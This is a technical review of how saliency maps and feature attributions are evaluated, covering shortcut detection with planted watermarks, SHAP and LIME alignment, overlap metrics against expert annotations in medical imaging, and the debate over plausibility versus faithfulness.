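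Brightness seems to account for much of this. When the researchers stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels, two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than its surroundings, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three kinds of network. Methods that multiply by the input have this flaw. The other two, deconvolution and one version of LRP, still highlighted the watermark, probably because of its edges. In a second experiment, with pictures of animals and vehicles, every method except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance when the picture was brighter.

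The maps gave watermarks the most importance in networks trained without them, but this is weaker evidence against the maps than it looks. The AUC of these networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had a watermark, so the watermark did affect their output, and a faithful map may highlight it. The comparison between informative and evenly spread watermarks is stronger evidence against the maps. Networks trained with informative watermarks relied on them as a shortcut, as their performance showed, but the maps barely reflected this. The result covers absolute values from five methods, not the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or occlusion. For the methods tested, a highlighted hospital mark is not evidence of a shortcut unless the highlight is clearly weaker for a control network trained on films where the mark is uninformative.

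### Recovering true effects in business research

Many researchers use attributions to learn about the world rather than about the model. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% treated the results as evidence about real relationships, such as what makes customers leave. In leading journals, the share was 16.1%.

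Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets with known effects, trained the best model they could find for each, and measured how well explanations of the model matched those effects in two ways. Direction alignment is how often a feature's attribution moves the same way as the true outcome when the feature changes. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the model and their importance in the true process. Both measures were high on average, and SHAP recovered directions better than LIME. But both methods did much worse on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, which for direction is close to chance. Correlated features lowered alignment more than any other property of the data.

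Explanations of more accurate models matched the known answer better, but high accuracy did not guarantee a match. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. When several models fit the data equally well but their maps disagree, not all of the maps can correctly show which features matter in the world, even if each correctly describes its own model.

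This suggests a way to check explanations when the right answer isn't known, by training several equally good models and seeing whether their explanations agree. The table shows how strongly agreement correlated with alignment across the simulated datasets.

| | Direction alignment | Strength alignment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, agreement of explanations | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP, agreement of predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
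| LIME, agreement of explanations | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME, agreement of predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Agreement between explanations is a good indicator of whether the ranking of features is reliable, but a poor one for the direction of their effects. Checking for agreement is more useful for detecting unreliable explanations than for confirming reliable ones. If every good model exploits the hospital's mark, their explanations will agree about it, but a doctor would still be wrong to conclude that the mark has anything to do with the disease. Another limitation is that Wang and colleagues calculated the true importance by applying the same explanation method to the true process, so their measure of strength would miss a fault that affects both calculations equally. They recommend using attributions to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

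### Do the results carry over?

Chest X-rays differ greatly from images of cartoon birds and Tetris pieces. A real lesion has no clean outline, several signs of disease overlap, and nobody can list the features that suffice for a diagnosis. The FunnyBirds rankings change between networks even when the images stay the same, so they may not hold for real scans either. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings on separate images from the same benchmark, which is impossible with real scans if the right answer is unknown.

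Hesse and colleagues reply that their dataset, FunnyBirds, is like a laboratory experiment, which gives up realism for control. Adding real backgrounds and textured parts left their results largely unchanged, but they still recommend testing on natural images as well. Zhou and colleagues make their data more realistic by starting from real photographs, and suggest that generative models could add more natural features than watermarks and blur.

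The laboratory argument is convincing when a failure has a cause that would also affect real images. Multiplying by brightness, for example, distorts a map of an X-ray just as it distorts a map of a cat. The argument is less convincing when the benchmark itself may have caused the failure. Hesse and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM's low completeness on some networks could be due to the small size of the bird parts. Grad-CAM might do better on a disease that affects a whole lung.

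Success on one of these tests generalizes less well than failure. Zhou and colleagues' best method did well on watermarks but was much less consistent on other alterations, so finding a metal token does not show that a method would find a faint haze. The most relevant test for a hospital therefore uses its own films, the architecture it intends to use, and a planted feature as similar as possible to the shortcut it is worried about.

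## Measuring agreement with experts

A saliency map can correctly show what the model relied on and still highlight something no radiologist would look at. Measuring a map's agreement with experts requires a record of what the experts expect to see, called the expert reference, and a score for how closely the map matches it. The score can be misleadingly high if the experts saw the map before they gave their opinion, or if the disease fills half the image.

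### What experts can record

| Expert reference | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | The exact extent of a finding | Slow to draw, and experts differ where edges are blurred |
| Box | Rough position and size | Includes healthy tissue around the finding |
| Point | The most typical spot of a finding | Contains nothing about its extent |
| Eye-tracking | Where the expert looked, and for how long | People also look at things that turn out not to matter |
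| Ranking of features or regions | Relative importance | Contains nothing about location within a region |
| Rating of a finished map | Whether the expert accepts this map | Useless for any other map, and the map can sway the expert |

Boxes are quicker to draw than outlines but less exact. A round lesion fills 79% of the tightest box around it, so a map that matched the lesion exactly would still miss about a fifth of the box. A thin diagonal shadow, such as the edge of a collapsed lung, fills far less of its box.

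The question experts are asked matters as much as the tool they use. Most outlines show where a finding is, but a test of plausibility requires experts to mark the parts of the image they would rely on, which can be different. For example, radiologists usually judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so they rely partly on the ribs at either side, which an outline of the heart leaves out.

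Eye-tracking records where experts look, which can then be compared with a saliency map. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) compared the gaze of five radiologists on chest X-rays with Grad-CAM maps and with the attention maps of another network. They ignored which disease each map explained, which suits gaze data because a radiologist looks for every disease at once and produces a single gaze record. On one measure, Grad-CAM agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other. This was a "shuffled" measure, a type that gaze researchers use to avoid giving credit for places people look at on every image.

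Sometimes researchers infer the reference from data they already have. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) used the white pixels of handwritten digits, the boxes that come with ImageNet photographs, and a region around the corners of the mouth for pictures of smiling people. This takes almost no work, but the reference then reflects what the researchers assume people would rely on. For a medical image, somebody with medical training has to make that judgment.

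### Mark first, then look at the map

Experts should mark an image before they see its saliency map. A radiologist who has seen a bright patch over the left lung on the map may notice a faint shadow there that they would otherwise have missed. Their outline would then agree with the map partly because the map influenced it. The evaluator should hide the model's output for the same reason.

Ratings of finished maps can't meet this condition, but a control can show how much it matters. The evaluator can mix in some maps from other patients. If experts rate these nearly as highly as the correctly matched maps, their ratings provide little information about the matched maps.

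Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any one map can match them all. A common measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose one radiologist marks 12 squares of a film as pneumonia, another marks 13, and 10 of those squares are the same. Their marks cover 15 squares in total, so the IoU is 10/15, or 0.67. A map that reproduced the first radiologist's marks exactly would score only 0.67 against the second's.

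The level of agreement among experts sets a practical limit on how well a saliency map can be expected to match them, so an IoU of 0.6 could be poor or excellent depending on that limit. To estimate it, the evaluator can build a consensus from several experts, then compare both the map and an additional expert's annotation with that consensus. The map could in principle match the consensus better than the additional expert does, because a consensus averages out individual quirks.

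### Overlap on a small grid

Let $H$ be the set of cells the expert marked and $S$ the set of cells the map selects. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap S|}{|H \cup S|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap S|}{|H|}$$

Precision is the share of the area highlighted in the map that the expert also marked, and recall is the share of the expert's marked area that is also highlighted in the map. Suppose a film is divided into a 10-by-10 grid, and a radiologist marks a block of 12 cells. The map's 20 highest-scoring cells include 9 of those 12, and its 10 highest-scoring cells include 8.

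| Selection | Cells shared | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's top 20 cells | 9 | 9/23 = 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Map's top 10 cells | 8 | 8/14 = 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Every cell | 12 | 12/100 = 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 20 random cells, on average | 2.4 | about 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Random block of 4 by 5 cells, on average | 5.1 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

**Thresholds.** The first two rows describe the same map. Halving the selection removed nine wrong cells and only one right one, so the IoU rose from 0.39 to 0.57. The selection's size also limits the IoU, because a selection of 20 cells can't score above 12/20, or 0.60, against a region of 12. Trying many thresholds and reporting the best one will make any method look better than it is. The threshold should come from separate images or from the way the software displays the map.

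Published thresholds vary. Bang and colleagues selected pixels more than one standard deviation above the mean for gradient maps, and pixels above half the maximum for Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also used half the maximum, and repeated the calculation at 0.3 and 0.7. Thresholds based on the maximum are fragile because one very bright speck raises them and can shrink the selection to almost nothing. Another option is to select as many cells as the expert marked, which makes precision and recall equal, so a single number describes both.

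**Region size.** The same small error lowers IoU more for a small finding than for a large one. If a map selects a block of the right shape but one column too far to the right, its IoU is 0.60 for a region of 3 by 4 cells and 0.78 for one of 6 by 8. A map is also more likely to overlap a large region by chance. Selecting every cell gives an IoU of 0.12 here, but would give 0.50 for a disease that covers half the film. An average over findings of different sizes mostly reflects which findings the dataset contains, so results should be broken down by size or by disease.

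The odds of matching the map's 9-cell overlap with the expert's region by chance depend on whether the 20 cells are scattered or clustered. Scattered cells would share 9 or more with the region about once in 70,000 tries. Clustered cells are the fairer comparison, because saliency maps, especially Grad-CAM's, tend to form compact patches. A block of 4 by 5 cells can lie on the grid in 42 positions, 8 of which share at least 9 cells with the region, so a block placed at random would do as well as the map almost one time in five. The block does so well partly because this finding is near the middle, as many findings are. A still stricter control is to use one fixed region for every film, such as the area that experts marked most often on other films. If a map can't beat that region, it has not located anything in the individual patient.

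### Measures that need no threshold

The pointing game uses only the highest point of the map. An image counts as a hit if that point lies inside the expert's region, and the score is the share of images that are hits, called the hit rate. On the grid above, a random point would score 12%. A map with its peak on the lesion counts as a hit even if 90% of its importance lies outside it.

Coarse maps are at a disadvantage in the pointing game. After software enlarges a Grad-CAM grid, the peak lies at the center of one of the grid's cells. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that a finding narrower than a cell can fall between two centers, so that no weighting of the cells could produce a hit. They argue that a finding needs to span at least two cells in each direction, or about four cells. On a 7 by 7 grid that is 8% of the image, far more than a small nodule covers. They tested this by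 combining the last layer of a network with a finer one. The combination raised the hit rate by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest, and the shift from large to small gains occurred at an object size between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

Another measure is the share of importance inside the region, which Zhou and colleagues calculated for planted features. With an expert's region, researchers call it the energy inside the region. Since a larger region catches more energy, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also divide by the region's share of the image and call the ratio lift:

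$$\text{lift} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} \phi_i \,\big/ \sum_i \phi_i}{|H| / n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cells, and the map contains only positive values. If 54% of the importance falls on the radiologist's 12 cells, the lift is 0.54/0.12 = 4.5. A uniform map has a lift of 1.

Lift values are only partly comparable between datasets with findings of very different sizes, although Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues say they are. The maximum lift is $n/|H|$, which is 8.3 for the 12 cells and only 2 for a region that covers half the image. On brain scans, Grad-CAM had a typical lift of 1.65, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' own weighting, applied to the same layer, had 2.19. The tumors occupy only a few percent of each scan, so even a lift of 2.19 means that most of the importance lies outside the tumor. The energy is therefore worth reporting next to the lift.

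Neither measure can handle maps with negative values. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, treat the sign of the attribution as a prediction. They build mosaics of four photographs, two of which belong to the class being explained. In those two, positive importance counts as a true positive and negative importance as a false negative. In the other two, positive importance counts as a false positive and negative importance as a true negative. The same definitions can be applied to an expert's region. Suppose the positive attributions sum to 6 inside the region and 4 outside it, and the negative ones sum to −2 inside and −8 outside. Precision is then 6/(6 + 4) = 0.60, and recall is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. This recall is the share of the importance inside the region that has the right sign, while the recall in the table is the share of the region that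 the map covers, so a reader comparing two papers needs to know which one each of them used.

If the expert ranks features instead of marking an area, Spearman's rank correlation compares that ranking with the order of the attributions. Suppose a doctor ranks five measurements, and the attributions give the same order except that the first and second are swapped, as are the fourth and fifth. The sum of the squared differences is 4, and the correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 4/(5 \cdot 24) = 0.8$. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 score at least this high, so a random ranking has a 1 in 15 chance of reaching 0.8. With a list this short, the correlation doesn't mean much unless it is measured over many patients.

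Bang and colleagues compared 195 image classifiers and found that IoU and the pointing game ranked them in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The choice of metric matters more when evaluating a single map. A doctor who glances at the brightest spot needs that spot to be in the right place, while a surgeon who plans to cut along the edge of the highlighted region needs a high IoU.

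### Shared Interest and explanation alignment

These measures produce one number per image, so a developer can sort thousands of maps without looking at them. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues introduced Shared Interest for this purpose in 2022. It calculates the IoU between each saliency map and a human annotation, which lets the developer look for recurring patterns in a model's behavior instead of relying on a few hand-picked examples.

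Bang and colleagues turned this into a measure of the whole model. If $A_i$ is the agreement on image $i$, measured by IoU or by the pointing game, the model's explanation alignment over $N$ images is the average:

$$\text{EA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

They propose reporting it next to accuracy. To show why, they put a small colored square in the corner of each handwritten digit and trained two networks. Each digit had its own color for one network, and the colors were random for the other. They then calculated gradient maps.

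| | Trained with random colors | Trained with a color for each digit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colors match digits | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when colors are random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Mean IoU with the digit | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Peak of the map on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Peak of the map on the square | 0% | 93.7% |

The second network would do better on an ordinary test set, in which colors match digits. Its low explanation alignment reveals the problem even if the evaluator didn't suspect the square beforehand. Even the sound network has an IoU of only 0.29, because gradient maps are speckled and rarely fill a digit. That score would be hard to interpret without the other network for comparison.

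The method also worked on photographs of faces. Bang and colleagues trained a network to detect smiles using pictures in which nearly all the smiling people had black hair and nearly all the others had blond hair. The network was 93.6% accurate on similar pictures but 66.2% when hair color no longer helped. The peak of its Grad-CAM map never fell on the mouth. For a network trained on balanced pictures, the peak was on the mouth 26.3% of the time.

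Another of their experiments shows that the measured agreement depends heavily on the reference. They trained three more networks on the balanced pictures, all 92% or 93% accurate, and compared the maps with outlines of several parts of the face. The map's peak was on the mouth in 84% of the pictures for the first network, 0.2% for the second and 39% for the third. The second network mostly highlighted the nose. Judged by the mouth alone, it would look as bad as the network that had learned hair color, even though it was trained on balanced data. If the reference is enlarged to all of the facial skin, all three networks reach 99% and the score can't distinguish them. The experts therefore need to mark, separately, every region that would be an acceptable basis for the decision.

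The saliency method also affects the result. Across the ImageNet classifiers, mean IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. With gradients, vision transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, which Bang and colleagues attribute to the rectangular patches that appear in transformers' gradient maps. Explanation alignment is therefore useful for comparing two models only if the same saliency method suits both.

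### Chest X-rays and the radiologist benchmark

Medical researchers have tested agreement more thoroughly than most, because radiologists already outline lesions for other purposes. In one of the earlier studies, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) applied eight saliency methods to networks that detect pneumonia and collapsed lungs. They measured how well each map's highest values overlapped the area experts had marked. They also trained the same architecture twice from different random starting points and compared the maps. The similarity of the two networks' maps varied significantly between methods, and maps from different architectures were even less similar. A method's maps may therefore stop agreeing with experts after the network is retrained. The researchers concluded that saliency maps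 need more scrutiny before anyone uses them in such a high-risk field.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) added a human benchmark in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) says that radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and three other radiologists then marked the same X-rays. Comparing their marks with the outlines shows how well a competent human does the same task. The study tested seven saliency methods on several architectures. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

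Their films and outlines have become a standard test. *Beyond Diagnosis* uses them to test whether general-purpose chatbots that accept images can locate disease. *MedicalPatchNet* uses them to evaluate a classifier that scores each patch of a film separately and so needs no post hoc method. *XBench* (2025) extends the question to seven models trained on pairs of images and text.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) give the most detailed recent figures in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on films from the NIH, then tested them on films from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings on the Stanford films, they could compare the saliency maps with the point radiologists had marked as most representative of the finding.

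| | Hit rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.888 | 0.862 to 0.915 |
| Grad-CAM, convolutional network | 0.575 | 0.529 to 0.619 |
| Grad-CAM, vision transformer | 0.381 | 0.336 to 0.425 |

To place a map between chance and the human ceiling, one can calculate

$$\frac{A_{\text{map}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{expert}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

If the outlines covered 12% of a film on average (an illustrative figure), the result would be 0.59 for the convolutional network and 0.34 for the transformer. The transformer's figure is low partly because Grad-CAM suits transformers poorly. When Chapagai and colleagues measured how much of each map fell on the chest, Grad-CAM's results for the transformer hardly correlated with those of LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other.

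The averages combine very different results for different diseases. The convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time on the NIH films, but hit thickening of the pleura, the thin membrane around the lungs, only 5% of the time on the Hanoi films. An enlarged heart takes up a large part of a film and is always in roughly the same place, so always pointing to one fixed spot would also do well. Pleural thickening is often a narrow band that a coarse grid can't resolve.

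The hit rate also depends on whether the evaluator includes findings the model missed. On the Stanford films, the convolutional network's hit rate was 0.541 for all findings with an outline and 0.687 for those it had flagged. The transformer's hit rate was 0.368 for all outlined findings and only 0.151 for those it had flagged. A map of a missed finding explains a low score, so there is less reason to expect its peak to fall on the lesion. Both figures are informative, but anyone who reports only one should specify which it is.

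Chapagai and colleagues also used a measure that requires no expert, which they call anatomical enrichment. They had software outline the chest on each film and calculated the lift for that region. For the findings the convolutional network flagged, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site. The measure can detect maps that highlight the corners of the film, but it can't show whether a map highlights a lesion or healthy lung.

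### Two dermatologists and five methods

In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists graded features instead of drawing regions. They looked at 100 pictures of melanomas, all of which the network had classified correctly, and graded each from 0 to 2 for three standard warning signs: asymmetry, irregular borders and variety of color. Then they graded the maps of five methods without knowing which method had produced them. Equal grades counted as total agreement and a difference of one as partial agreement.

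| Method | Total agreement | Partial agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.0% | 53.6% | 6.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 36.6% | 51.4% | 12.0% |
| LIME | 35.6% | 54.2% | 10.2% |
| Eigen-CAM | 32.0% | 54.4% | 13.6% |
| Score-CAM | 30.2% | 54.4% | 15.4% |

The main figure for Grad-CAM is 93.6%, the sum of total and partial agreement. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because a map that always received the middle grade would never differ from the lesion by more than one grade and would score 100%. If the map and the lesion were both graded at random, with all three grades equally likely, the sum would be 78%, with total agreement in 33% of cases. For asymmetry and borders, where this calculation applies, Grad-CAM reached total agreement in 43% of cases, so it probably does better than chance, but not by much.

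The grades also don't record location. For asymmetry, the dermatologists graded how irregular the map looked, so LIME's patchwork of segments matched most melanomas simply because melanomas are irregular too. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues recognize this. The border grades have a similar flaw, since a map that highlighted the smooth half of a border would count as fully agreeing with a lesion whose other half was irregular.

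Color required a different procedure because every heatmap has many colors. The dermatologists imagined a map of the most important color abnormalities and compared it with the real one. This takes location into account, but they formed the reference while looking at the real map. According to the paper's text, Grad-CAM was the best method for color, with 40% total agreement, but its table gives 34.5% for Grad-CAM and 37.5% for Eigen-CAM. The dermatologists complained that Eigen-CAM just puts a rectangle over the whole lesion.

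Both experts ranked Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ as the two maps they preferred most, and LIME and Eigen-CAM as the two they preferred least. But LIME came second in measured agreement when total and partial agreement are added together, so the experts' preferences did not match their measured agreement. Another program had also removed most of the surrounding skin from the pictures before the network received them, so any method would tend to highlight the lesion.

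### When experts can't draw an outline

Some diseases, such as glaucoma, have no lesion to outline. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors diagnose it partly from the shape of the optic disc, where the nerve begins at the back of the eye. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) therefore used general medical knowledge as the reference. They divided the disc into six sectors and treated the rest of the picture as a seventh. Early damage usually appears in the lower and upper sectors on the side nearest the temple, and the sector between them is damaged most at a later stage.

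The researchers trained 20 networks and started with nine saliency methods. They dropped guided backpropagation and Score-CAM because the maps changed too little after training on partly random labels. For each remaining map, they selected the pixels above 75% of the maximum value, calculated the share in each sector, and counted how often each sector had the largest share. In their own glaucoma images, the middle sector on the temple side ranked first 23% of the time, the lower sector on that side 17% and the upper sector 10%. The background ranked first 17% of the time. In images from the G1020 collection, the background ranked first most often, at 28%.

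Sigut and colleagues conclude that the maps generally don't agree with medical criteria, but they did not correct for the size of the sectors. The background is probably much larger than any sector of the disc, so it would often rank first even in a map of random specks. The 28% may be less than the background's share of the picture, and calculating lift would have shown whether it is. The result for G1020 also has a simpler explanation. The networks were hardly better than guessing on that collection, and there is no reason to expect maps of a network that can't recognize glaucoma to highlight its signs.

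Three-dimensional scans are hard to annotate because outlining a lesion means drawing on many slices. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist with five years of experience instead rated finished maps from two kinds of network, 50 each for breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. The radiologist judged whether each map highlighted the right slice and whether it pointed to the core of the lesion.

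| | Right slice: breast, lung, knee | Lesion core: breast, lung, knee |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, convolutional network | 23, 14, 0 (37 of 150) | 0, 0, 0 (0 of 150) |
| Attention maps, transformer | 40, 49, 47 (136 of 150) | 26, 28, 3 (57 of 150) |

The Grad-CAM maps never located the lesion in 150 attempts, which is strong evidence that they are useless for this purpose, whoever does the rating. The evidence comparing the two methods is weaker because the networks differ as well as the maps. On knee scans, the transformer was also the far better classifier, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.69. The radiologist didn't know which network a map came from, but the maps look so different that they are easy to tell apart after a few examples. Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one rater and no outlines from which to calculate IoU. On knee scans, the transformer's maps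 found the right slice in 47 of 50 cases but the torn cartilage in only 3, so it helps to rate the two separately.

A larger panel can reduce the influence of any one person's taste. Sigut and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 14 clinicians judged 13 methods on scans of three eye diseases, and the best method for one medical problem was not necessarily the best for another.

### How rarely researchers measure it

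Overlap measures also work outside ordinary images. *Are Artificial Intelligence Models Listening Like Cardiologists?* uses IoU to compare Grad-CAM maps of heart sounds with the heartbeat phases that annotators marked, after drawing a box around each highlight. It uses only ten recordings per class, all correctly classified, so it can't show where the maps point when the model is wrong. *Saliency-Bench* collects eight datasets with reference annotations, on subjects from cancer to pets, and scores maps by IoU and the pointing game.

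Such comparisons are still uncommon in much of medicine. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 75 studies that explained neural networks for brain scans. In 26, the researchers did not check the explanations against biology, and in 31 they did so only in words, often by noting that earlier papers had mentioned the same brain regions. Matching regions to earlier papers is a very weak test because a large literature links most parts of the brain to something. Only 18 studies compared explanations with a reference quantitatively. Of those, 6 used post hoc methods and 12 used models with built-in explanations.

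Many of the 18 references came from sources other than experts marking images. One study used brain tissue examined after death, and others used patients' scores on memory tests. Four studies used repeated scans of patients who went on to develop Alzheimer's disease. Subtracting one scan from the other shows where the brain changed, and no saliency map could have influenced the result. In three of those four studies, models that generate a picture of the disease's effects matched this reference substantially better than guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM).

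## What agreement with expectations does and does not show

When a saliency map doesn't match the regions experts marked, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut, the explanation method may have produced a wrong map, the experts may have marked too little of the image, or the classifier may have found a legitimate cue that doctors don't use. The agreement score can be equally low in all four cases, and a high score is ambiguous too.

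### Diagnosing a mismatch

In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) show that an agreement score can badly misjudge a correct explanation. They trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits, where the exact contribution of each pixel is its weight times its value. The largest contribution was always inside the box around the digit, so the model scored 100% in the pointing game. They then changed the weight of the top left pixel by the same amount for every class, so that this pixel always contributed most. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing game score fell to 0%.

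Wang and Wang conclude that when an explanation doesn't match expectations, the fault lies in the model, not the explanation. This is right for their example, where the attributions are exact by construction, but post hoc methods don't guarantee exact attributions. Even in their example, the right map depends on whether it is meant to explain a logit or a probability. The corner pixel adds the same amount to every logit, so it cancels out of the probabilities and should be highlighted only in a map of the logit.

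The tests from the earlier sections can separate the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | Cover the highlighted region, then random regions of the same shape | The score falls no further for the highlighted region |
| Shortcut in the model | Swap the feature between images, then test the model at another hospital | The score follows the feature, and accuracy drops where the feature no longer predicts the label |
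| Expert reference | Have more experts mark the same images without seeing the map | The new experts mark the region that the map highlights |
| Legitimate cue | Swap the feature, then check whether it predicts the disease elsewhere | The score follows the feature, which predicts the disease everywhere for a medically sound reason |

The covering test should come first, because whether a cue is legitimate matters only if the classifier uses it. Suppose a map for pneumonia highlights the shoulders. If covering them lowers the logit by 0.1, and covering random regions does the same, the map is probably wrong. The evaluator should also show the classifier the shoulders alone, in case the same information is available elsewhere in the image. If covering the shoulders lowers the logit by 1.5, the classifier uses something there.

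The cue might be a metal token, which a swap would reveal, or the position of the shoulder blades, which often overlap the lungs when a patient is too ill to stand for the X-ray. Every hospital has very ill patients in bed, so the shoulder-blade cue could still work at a new hospital, but it is evidence of how sick a patient is rather than what is wrong with their lungs. No test on the model can settle whether using that cue is acceptable. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject.

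### When a match means little

A map can match the experts' region simply because it is broad. Lift and randomly placed blocks help to detect this. A map can also match because of the structure of the image. Wang and Wang point out that an edge detector would do well in the pointing game. To check for this, the evaluator can give a copy of the classifier random weights and score its maps against the same expert reference.

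A map can also mark the correct region while the reader misunderstands why the classifier relies on it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and on an X-ray the drain often lies inside the area that a radiologist would outline. If a classifier had learned only to recognize drains, its maps could be faithful and still agree well with the experts. But the classifier would miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Covering only the drain, or testing on X-rays taken before treatment, would expose the problem.

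### The dispute over plausibility

Many researchers want explanations to be plausible as well as faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility among their requirements because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. A radiologist can examine a highlighted shadow in the lung and form an opinion about it, but can do little with a highlighted patch of empty background. Among 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, plausibility was the property measured most often, in 68 of them.

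In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin and colleagues argue against using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. They respond to six arguments for using it, some more convincingly than others.

Jin and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes a bee by the flower it is sitting on. A heatmap of the flower is baffling on its own but clear with a caption naming the flower, even though nobody would accept a flower as proof of a bee. People can therefore understand an explanation without finding its features plausible, but in this example they need the caption to do so. People who get only a heatmap have to guess what it means, which is easier when it highlights something familiar.

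Once a saliency map is known, its plausibility gives no further information about whether it is faithful to the model, because plausibility is calculated from only the map and the human reference. Across many maps, though, the two properties can still be related. Suppose half of all maps are faithful, 90% of classifiers rely on the lungs, and an unfaithful map highlights the lungs 30% of the time. A map that highlights the lungs then has a 75% chance of being faithful. If the unfaithful maps instead come from a method that always outlines the lungs, the chance is only 47%. Plausibility can therefore be evidence of faithfulness, but only for someone who already knows a good deal about the classifiers and the method.

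A plausible explanation makes people more willing to accept a prediction, including a wrong one. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that hid a model's unfairness led 47 law students to trust its bail decisions more. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users want to understand how a model reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is right, and they therefore consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

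Jin and colleagues also prove that persuasion has limited value even for accuracy. Let $a_H$ be a doctor's accuracy alone and $a_M$ the model's. The doctor accepts the model's advice with probability $p_+$ when it is right and $p_-$ when it is wrong, and otherwise decides alone. If we assume that the doctor's own accuracy is the same on both kinds of case, the accuracy of the pair is

$$a_{\text{team}} = a_M\,p_+ + a_H\big[a_M(1-p_+) + (1-a_M)(1-p_-)\big]$$

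If explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong advice, the doctor accepts both at the same rate, so $p_+ = p_- = p$ and the formula becomes $p\,a_M + (1-p)\,a_H$. This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so the pair can't be more accurate than the better of the two. With a doctor at 80%, a model at 85% and $p = 0.9$, the pair's accuracy is 84.5%. If the doctor accepts 95% of the right advice but only 50% of the wrong advice, the pair's accuracy rises to about 90%.

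The theorem assumes that doctors accept or reject advice based only on how plausible the explanation is. In practice, they also look at the film, so they can reject some wrong advice without help from the map. But a map that always looks convincing still doesn't help them decide when to reject the advice, so Jin and colleagues suggest aiming for explanations that are more plausible when the model is right than when it is wrong.

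Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a microscope, whose job is to show what is there. They argue against judging a saliency map by common knowledge, the way people judge each other's explanations. Wang and Wang altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, and an untrained network then classified 99.96% of them correctly. A trained network of the same design reached 72.23% on the original photographs. Grad-CAM highlighted the objects for the trained network but not for the untrained one. Under a plausibility score, the untrained network's maps would count as failures of Grad-CAM, although there is no reason to expect that network to rely on the objects.

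The remaining two arguments are that a plausible map indicates that the model has learned sensible features, and that it indicates that the prediction is likely to be right. Jin and colleagues answer that better features improve the model, not the explanation method, and that nothing in the usual methods links a plausible map to a correct prediction.

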